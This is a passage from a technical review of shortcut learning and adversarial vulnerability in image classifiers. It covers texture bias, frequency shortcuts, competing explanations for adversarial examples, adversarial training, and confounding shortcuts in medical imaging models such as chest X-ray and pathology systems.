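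Small networks are not safe from shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every network size when they trained without extra weight on rare groups. They also found that adding this weight can fail to help a large network, which can satisfy the weighted loss by memorising the rare examples.

### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about what networks learn from ordinary photographs is that they rely on texture more than shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

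The training data help explain why networks rely on texture more than shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time, so its architecture did not prevent it from learning shape.

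More recent work disputes the size of the effect and whether it should be called a texture bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) note that texture covered the background as well as the object in the hybrid images, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from around the object raises a network's shape score, although the object's shape stays the same.

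Burgert and colleagues suppressed cues one at a time instead of making them compete. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape.

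The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles do. Both suggest that ResNet-50 makes little use of an object's overall outline, since it still performs well when that outline is cut into nine pieces. The 80% figure may also understate the role of texture, because a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half the texture by the researchers' measure. A network could also prefer texture when cues conflict and still recognize objects without it.

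Some current image networks still mostly follow texture on hybrid images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds this in standard networks, and finds that guidance from language during training shifts them markedly towards shape. Burgert and colleagues similarly found that models trained on images with text came closest to human behaviour.

Reliance on texture is harder to judge in chatbots that accept images. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) asked models to name 1,160 Pokémon characters from colour pictures and then from silhouettes. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 79.0% to 49.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78.2% to 23.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's barely changed (27.6% to 27.4%). These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Silhouettes also remove colour and internal lines, and they look unlike most training images, so the drops don't show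 how much the models rely on texture.

### Frequency shortcuts

Some shortcuts have no everyday name. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies form fine detail. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for small sets of frequencies that were enough to trigger a label. They removed one frequency at a time from images of a class, ranked the frequencies by how much each removal raised the loss, and kept the top 5%. They then filtered every test image to leave only those frequencies.

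With this filter for zebras, a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes still recognised 80% of zebras. It also labelled 11.8% of the other images "zebra", up from 0.2% before filtering. The network labelled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra" with 99.84% confidence.

Whether networks find coarse or fine patterns easier to learn depends on what distinguishes the classes in a particular dataset. Wang and colleagues gave one class of artificial images a distinctive band of frequencies, and networks learned that class first whether the band was low or high.

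This also makes shortcuts hard to remove by changing the training images. Training on repainted pictures, which had increased reliance on shape, removed the zebra shortcut but produced a new one for Siamese cats. When images kept only the top 5% of frequencies for that class, the network recognised 98% of Siamese cats but also labelled 55% of all other images as Siamese cats. This shortcut seems to be based on shape, so a network that prefers shape can still learn an unsound rule.

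### Where a shortcut sits in the network

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether one layer is responsible for a shortcut, since engineers could then concentrate on repairing that layer. They divided networks into six blocks of layers, trained some blocks on data with a spurious correlation and the others on the same data without it, and measured errors on clean test images. Training the early blocks on clean data shows how much they contribute to encoding the spurious cue, while training the later blocks on clean data shows how much useful information the early ones have lost, which the researchers call forgetting.

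They found that no single block accounted for the whole problem. They summarize that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious cue, while deep layers mostly forget the core cue, which is the one that works on clean data. The main experiments support the claim about deep layers well, since the last block accounted for 67 to 88% of the forgetting in every network and dataset.

Which layers encode a shortcut cue depends on the cue. When the cue was a digit in the corner of the picture, the second and third blocks of a small vision transformer accounted for about 80% of the encoding. When it was a person's gender, in CelebA, the fifth block accounted for 59 to 65% in all four networks. Recognizing gender in a photograph takes more processing than detecting a digit, which is a simple pattern that early layers can pick up.

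"Forgetting" is also a slightly misleading word for what happens in the last block, a single layer that turns internal features into an answer. Giving clean data to that layer alone removed most of the added error, so the layers below it must still have held much of the core information. Le and colleagues found the same on Waterbirds when they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on equal numbers of images from each group. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82%.

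Le and colleagues also compared convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, with vision transformers, which cut it into patches and pass information between all of them. Both types learned the Waterbirds shortcut. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 46% to 70% in three convolutional networks and was 65% and 66% in two transformers.

The networks differed more internally. For each unit near the output, the researchers measured what fraction of the image area it responded to was background. The average was 0.45 in a ResNet-18 and 0.14 in a transformer. The transformer's worst-group accuracy was still 22 points below its average accuracy, so the lower figure doesn't mean it had less of a shortcut. Its units responded across the whole image, and some of its components mixed the spurious region with the object, so there was no clear set of units to remove. These measurements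 rely on heatmaps, which have their own problems.

Convolutional networks did better in a different test. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) reports that transformers trained on images with planted artificial cues almost entirely ignored the real content, especially without information about each patch's position. Convolutional networks were more resistant to the cues if training took small steps. The networks in the Waterbirds comparison had all trained on ImageNet first, which may have narrowed the gap between the two types.

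### Do scale and pretraining remove the tendency?

Pretraining on a large, varied dataset helps. BiT classified 55.5% of heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. But copies of BiT still varied far more on damaged images than on ordinary ones, so underspecification remained. The random seed used in pretraining also affected how much BERT relied on gender, so a shortcut can come from a stage that most users of a model never see or control.

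The evidence on network size is mixed. On Waterbirds, Le and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 63% for ResNet-50 and 46% for the smaller ResNet-18. On photographs of skin lesions, the larger network scored 22% and the smaller one 37%. In the frequency experiments, ResNet-50 had a weaker zebra shortcut than ResNet-18 but also had an airliner shortcut that ResNet-18 lacked.

Baranwal and colleagues conclude from their silhouette test that scale does not help, because open models with 1 to 26 billion parameters all scored between about 1 and 5%. This is weak evidence because the best open model in their main comparison could name only 13.4% of the characters even in full colour, so few of these models were good enough at naming the characters for the silhouettes to test whether scale helps.

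How a network is trained can matter more than its size. Burgert and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50. When they broke up local shape in the images, the version with basic training kept 28% of its accuracy, while the version with modern training kept 62%. Better training can therefore make a network use a wider range of cues.

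## Why can tiny changes to the input fool a network?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. For images, researchers usually set a limit, ε, on the change to each pixel. If x is the original image and δ the change, then |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and the network gives x + δ a different label although a person still sees the same thing. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, change its answer by altering each pixel by about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

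Slightly altered images help test what a network has learned. A tiny change leaves a cow's outline intact, so a network that gets the altered picture wrong must be sensitive to something other than the outline. Researchers disagree about the cause. The main explanations are that many tiny changes add up in large weighted sums, that the network uses patterns in the data that people can't see, and that its internal features overlap.

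### Many small changes add up

The linear account starts with a single weighted sum. If w is the list of weights, the score for an image is w·x, and the altered image scores w·x + w·δ. The most damaging change moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the effects point the same way. The score then moves by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 10,000 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the score changes by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0. A drop of that size turns a score of 0.5 ("cow") into −0.5 ("camel").

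A random change of the same size has almost no effect on the score. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and each pixel goes up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still fail on a deliberately chosen change that is no larger than the grain.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same thing to happen. A unit that replaces negative totals with zero is exactly linear whenever its total is positive, and designers like such units because they make training easier. To test this, they worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, then moved every pixel by ε in that direction. A type of network that normally misread about 1% of handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence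 of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were a quarter of the range from black to white, so people would notice them but could still read the digits. The error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, so the problem doesn't require a deep network.

They also tried a remedy, adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary loss on each image with the worst loss that an allowed change can cause:

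minimize over θ the average of max ℓ(θ; x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all allowed δ

The training procedure repeatedly alters images to fool the current version of the network, then trains the network on them with their correct labels. This cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86 to 90%, as expected if the effects of the noise cancel out.

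However, the strict form of the linear account is wrong. A network built from such units divides the space of possible images into regions and acts as a single weighted sum within each one. If a single weighted sum were enough to explain the errors, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. A looser form may still hold, because small effects can add up across many regions if the weights change only gradually from one to the next.

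Networks can be vulnerable even before they learn anything. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that the same procedure can reverse the output of fully connected networks with random weights. A complete explanation therefore can't depend only on what networks learn from data. The result doesn't explain why accurate networks remain vulnerable, though, because an untrained network's answers are meaningless to begin with.

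### Patterns that people do not see

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that networks respond to some faint patterns because those patterns help them get the right answer.

Suppose photographs of cows contain a faint, fixed pattern of lighter and darker pixels, and photographs of camels contain its reverse. The pattern shifts each pixel by only 0.005, which nobody would see because ordinary variation between photographs shifts each pixel by about 0.1. A network can average over 10,000 pixels, which reduces independent variation to about 0.001, so the pattern stands out by five standard deviations and identifies the animal almost perfectly. But changing each pixel by just 0.01 turns the cow pattern into the camel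 pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues define fragile patterns precisely, calling them "useful, non-robust features." Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the value of a cue, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The cue is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary picks the worst allowed change to each image. A fragile pattern is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a cue only for being useful, whether or not it is fragile.

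Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until a standard network called it a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to people. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet.

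| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the lower of the two but is stronger evidence, because in that version the images that looked like dogs were labelled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore have called real dogs cats. It could get dogs right only by learning from the alterations, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

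In roughly the reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network withstood small changes fairly well, although its training included no adversarial examples. The vulnerability must therefore come partly from the data.

### How the claim held up

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the mislabelling experiment, and that no replication attempt failed.

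Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether the alterations might have carried faint robust cues. A simple classifier he trained on robust cues alone reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the random labels, but only 6.81% with the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing. Robust cues therefore explain some of the random-label result, and the fixed-rule experiment gives much better support for fragile patterns.

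Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that fragile patterns can't be the whole explanation. He constructed altered images that fooled one network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For images altered in the standard way, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. A new network also learned nothing useful from his images. After training on them with labels set by a fixed rule, it classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% after training on images altered in the standard way. His alterations seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

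He also found a case where the data contain no obvious fragile pattern. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a ResNet-18 had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust early in training, so memorising the wrong labels appears to have made it fragile.

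A third commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn to classify ordinary images by training on another model's mistakes, without any adversarial changes. The mislabelling experiment may therefore be one case of a broader effect, in which wrong labels pass on what the first model had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but argue that it fits their view, because the second network can do well only if what it learns is useful on real images. They also say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from fragile patterns, only that fixing networks' quirks would not eliminate them all. Their experiments support that narrower claim well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations, separating examples that use fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which don't.

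### Overlapping internal features

Superposition could also make a network vulnerable. A network can suppress interference between overlapping features when few are active at once, but an adversary can activate many together.

Suppose a "camel" feature has an inner product of 0.1 with each of 100 other features, and the network subtracts 0.2 from the camel feature's reading. If one of the other features is fully active, at strength 1, it adds a false 0.1, which the subtraction removes. But if an altered image activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.05, together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. The subtraction still leaves 0.3, so the network detects a camel that isn't there.

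In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that squeezed 100 known features into 20 dimensions. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and were generally easier to fool. Adversarial training instead reduced the number of features stored per dimension. But vulnerability dipped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

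Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a study first posted in October 2025, used a task with a known right answer: the network had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. They could therefore check that an alteration had fooled the network without changing the true answer. If W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_a and w_b are the directions the network uses to read off classes a and b, then the most effective change of a given total size from b towards a is proportional to

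Wᵀ(w_a − w_b)

The changes that a standard search found closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. But this task is unusually favorable to the theory, because a linear network without compression can represent the correct rule exactly, which leaves no other errors to exploit. Networks that classify photographs may have other errors even without compression.

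### Evidence from real image classifiers

Researchers can't yet control the amount of superposition in a whole image network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18 trained with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. With the same number of active entries, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. Altered images also activated more entries than ordinary ones, up to 2.8 times as many in the network's last stage.

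Reconstruction is a weak measure of superposition because activity that varies along fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlapped just as much. Shi and colleagues cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who counted features differently and found that the number can rise as a network becomes more robust.

Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer just before the answer in their vision transformers, which gave them more control. On CIFAR-10, they measured the correlation between how much each alteration affected classes other than the original and the target and how much the directions for those classes overlapped. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose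 from 0.14 to 0.79.

This is good evidence that overlap shapes how an alteration works, but much weaker evidence that overlap is why the network can be fooled. As Shi and colleagues point out, these networks' accuracy on altered images was low and about the same whatever the layer's width, so reducing the overlap in that layer did not protect them. Features in earlier layers may still have overlapped. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary.

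### Transfer, adversarial training and width

The three accounts make different predictions, but they can all be partly true. Small changes may add up along directions that matter because the data contain fragile patterns, and overlap may determine how the network stores those patterns.

| | Linear account | Fragile patterns | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alterations transfer between models | widely, since models learn similar weights | if both models learn the same patterns | if both models arrange features alike |
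| Adversarial training | needs hidden layers to work well | discourages useful cues, so ordinary accuracy may fall | reduces overlap, so the network has room for fewer features |
| More units per layer | makes resistance possible, not automatic | no clear prediction | helps if the number of features stays the same |

Each account has some evidence on transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on their mislabelled images. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by alterations made for another network. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, only 5% of alterations transferred when the input features were independent, but 98% did when strong correlations in the data forced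 every network into nearly the same arrangement. Nakkiran's non-transferring images are evidence against any account in which alterations always transfer.

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as we would expect from both the fragile-pattern and superposition accounts. But in the handwritten-digit experiments, it reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to about 0.78% with a larger network. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial task where ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile rule, while adversarial training produces one that is both accurate and robust.

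Varying a network's width should be the best test of whether superposition makes it easy to fool, since extra dimensions reduce the need for features to overlap. The toy networks behave as predicted, but a wider real network may just store more features, and the transformer results show no clear benefit from width. So far, superposition has been shown to cause this weakness in toy models and is a plausible contributor in image networks.

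### Defences in 2026

Adversarial training has improved a lot but hasn't solved the problem. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust image classifiers with the best ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel (about 3% of the brightness range), its most robust model gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.28% of images under attack. The 75.28% is an upper limit, because a better attack could cause more errors. On unaltered images, the ten most robust models average 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, with changes half as large, robust models get between 26% and 64% of images right under attack.

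These scores cover only changes within a fixed limit per pixel. A network that withstands all of them may still fail when the camera, the weather or the background changes.

### How a fragile pattern differs from a shortcut

A fragile pattern stops working when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the image. A shortcut stops working when a spurious correlation changes, as when cows walk onto a beach, and nobody has to tamper with anything. A cue can have either weakness, both or neither:

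| Cue for "cow" | Can a tiny change reverse it? | Does it fail in new places? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall outline | No | No |
| Fine detail of the coat | Yes | No |
| Grass in the background | No | Yes |
| Faint trace of the camera that took most cow pictures | Yes | Yes |

These examples are idealised, but the second row has some support. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile patterns are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, and not accidents of the dataset. A network that uses them has learned something true about cats, though it is easy to fool. The two problems overlap in the last row. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued in the *Distill* discussion that fragile patterns are a special case of models' reliance on superficial correlations. Their claim fits the camera trace better than the whiskers.

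A test for one weakness can therefore miss the other. A network that labels every grassy picture "cow" may easily pass a test that makes tiny changes to the input, since no tiny change turns grass into sand. Worst-group accuracy would expose that network but not one that relies on fine detail.

Adversarial training can even strengthen a shortcut. In the simple model of cows and camels, the background cue had a size of 1 and the shape cue a size of 0.1, and with ordinary training the classifier eventually came to rely on shape. If an adversary can change each cue by up to 0.1, the background cue shrinks only to 0.9, but the shape cue can shrink to zero on every photograph. Giving weight to shape therefore doesn't help in adversarial training, and the classifier keeps using the background however long it trains.

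Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on patterns that people can't perceive. A heatmap that highlights a dog's ears may look convincing even if the network is responding to something in those pixels that no viewer can see.

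## Which shortcuts have been found in medical AI?

In an X-ray, the machine, the markers in the corner and the patient's position all leave traces that radiologists overlook but a network can use. These traces can differ between hospitals or wards, as can the share of patients who are ill, so a network can predict a disease partly by recognising where an image came from. Researchers have found such shortcuts in X-rays and microscope images of tissue, and signs of them in recordings of speech.

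Many of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

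The main reason was that pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH's (1.2%). A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUC of 0.861. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without it. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with each one without it, the rule ranks 0.915 × 0.80, or about 73%, of the pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same system. These ties count as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

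A network can easily learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from each of the two hospital systems. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. But covering the token would probably not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

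The pneumonia network did at least as well in Indiana as at either of the hospital systems it was trained on. When the researchers tested it on one of those systems at a time, so that recognising the system could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its higher score on the pooled test exaggerated its skill at detecting pneumonia.

To confirm the cause, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each system varied.

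| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network seemed to do on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data. The Indiana figures are less certain, with margins of about 0.09 either way, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

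The team found another possible shortcut almost by accident. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without a single error in 6,254 images. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images that the emergency department's machines, from a different manufacturer, produced files with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the department an X-ray came from to help predict pneumonia. A hospital that trains and tests a network only on its own patients can therefore still end up with a shortcut.

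### Hip fractures and the scanner

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detected fractures in hip X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The study used 23,602 X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. The same image features identified the scanner model perfectly and predicted, with an AUC of 0.79, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. Records of the hospital's procedures, without any image, predicted fractures better than the images did (AUC 0.89).

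The researchers then tested what the model relied on. They paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with the most similar one that didn't, and repeated this with a longer list of variables to match each time. Matching breaks the link between those variables and fractures but leaves the fractures visible, so a model that detects the fracture itself should still do well.

| Variables matched | AUC |
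|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last score is no better than guessing. A more ordinary check, matched only on age and sex, would have missed the problem.

However, this model was poorly suited to detecting fractures. It used a network pretrained on everyday photographs and reduced each X-ray to ten numbers, chosen to capture the largest differences between images. The largest difference mostly reflected which scanner was used. These numbers may not have captured a thin crack in a bone. Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model zoomed in on the hip joint, worked at a higher resolution and had about twice as many training images.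 The test was less demanding because the data had fewer variables to match, but the result suggests that a network can learn to detect the fracture itself.

### When a patient's sex is a fair cue

Whether a cue is legitimate can depend on who uses the prediction. Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system that diagnoses patients by itself can benefit from information about the patient, even if nobody knows the system uses it. But the same behaviour is a problem in a system that advises a radiologist, who already knows the patient's age, sex and symptoms and may count them twice.

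Suppose the odds of a fracture are 1 to 20 for men in a clinic and 1 to 10 for women, and a particular woman's X-ray gives no evidence of whether she has one. Knowing her sex, the radiologist starts with odds of 1 to 10. If the model has inferred her sex from the image and doubled its estimate, the radiologist may mistake this for evidence from the bone and double the odds again, making them 1 to 5.

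In a simulation, Badgeley and colleagues combined the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84. A model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86. This small loss comes from all the patient variables together. Sex probably contributed little, since matching on age and sex barely changed the model's score. The researchers suggest giving the model the patient's details explicitly, so that a doctor can see how much each one adds. If the model raised a woman's estimated risk because she was past menopause, for example, the doctor could adjust for hormone replacement therapy.

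### COVID-19 and marks on the film

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such networks seemed accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals. According to the team's department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the networks relied on cues such as text markers and the patient's position rather than clinically significant signs.

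Testing on outside data showed that something was wrong, but not which cues were responsible. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the team looked for them. Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The researchers also transformed X-rays with generative methods and edited some by hand. Editing tests a suspected cue more directly than a saliency map does, because it changes the cue itself.

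DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough to show that a network relies on signs of disease, because a shortcut can work at the second hospital too. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network that learned to detect the tubes could score well wherever doctors use them, but it would miss patients who had not yet been treated, who most need the diagnosis.

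These COVID-19 networks probably did little harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that it was "safe to assume" clinical use was rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed at least one of them.

### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Many current systems for analysing tissue use a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on millions of small patches of microscope images. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and developers train a small classifier on those numbers for a task such as finding tumours. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so the patches from each hospital have a distinctive look.

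The pretraining uses no diagnoses, so it can't teach the model to associate a particular hospital with cancer, but it can make that shortcut possible later. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) explain in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this kind of training rewards a model for capturing any structure that recurs in the images, including stains and scanners. If one hospital then supplies most of the cancers for the small classifier's training set, the classifier can use that hospital's signature to predict cancer.

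PathoROB is a public benchmark that measures how strongly hospital signatures shape a model's features. It covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its robustness index looks at the patches whose features are most similar to those of a given patch, and counts two types of neighbour:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, and OS is the number with different biology from the same hospital. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has ten nearest neighbours: five tumour patches from A, three tumour patches from B, one normal patch from A and one normal patch from B. The index is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The five tumour patches from A don't count because they match on both biology and hospital, and the normal patch from B doesn't count because it matches on neither. The benchmark sums SO and OS over all patches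 before dividing.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for 20 foundation models and reports a correlation of 0.69 between the size of a model's training set and its robustness. Training set size is not the only factor, though. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) reports an index of 0.892 for its own model, trained on 575,000 slides, and 0.861 for Virchow2, trained on 3.1 million.

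According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop PathoROB, a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. As with a probe for grass, this shows that the features contain the information, but not that a diagnosis depends on it. BIFOLD also describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it had learned to associate with healthy tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the index, likewise found that patches from the same hospital led to wrong predictions.

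### A margin for every patch

The robustness index leaves out any patch with no SO or OS neighbours nearby. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images from breast cancer patients, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10 to 46% of patches contributed to a model's score. Their alternative, published in July 2026, is the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa. It searches outward from each patch until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each type, then compares their average distances:

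CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

A positive value means matching tissue from other hospitals is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. A value of 0.2 means the different tissue is 1.5 times as far away.

Across 20 models, the median margin on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and it was negative for seven. Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest median, but even in Virchow2, 12.9% of patches had a margin of zero or below. In Hibou-L, the lowest-scoring model, 99.3% did. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this difference, because Hibou-L and CONCH were both about 97% accurate when Grisi and colleagues classified patches as tumour or normal by their nearest neighbours.

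Grisi and colleagues also tested whether a low margin leads to a shortcut. They trained classifiers on data with a progressively stronger link between hospital and diagnosis. The lower a model's median margin, the more accuracy its classifier lost, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals from the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new hospitals. The older index predicted the losses on the training hospitals about as well, so the main advantage of CRoMa is that it shows which patches are at risk. Like worst-group accuracy, both measures work only for cues that someone has already labelled, such as the hospital.

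### What fine-tuning achieves

Further training can make pathology foundation models much more robust. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. Average performance on other tissue-analysis benchmarks also rose. The paper, from the company Waiv, does not explain the method, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which presents an open alternative called SPECTRA.

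SPECTRA uses a public set of images of the same tissue, stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven scanners. The model gets a patch made with one stain and scanner and has to find the patch showing the same spot among 900 made with another combination. Because all 900 share the same stain and scanner, the model can't use those cues to find the match and has to use the tissue.

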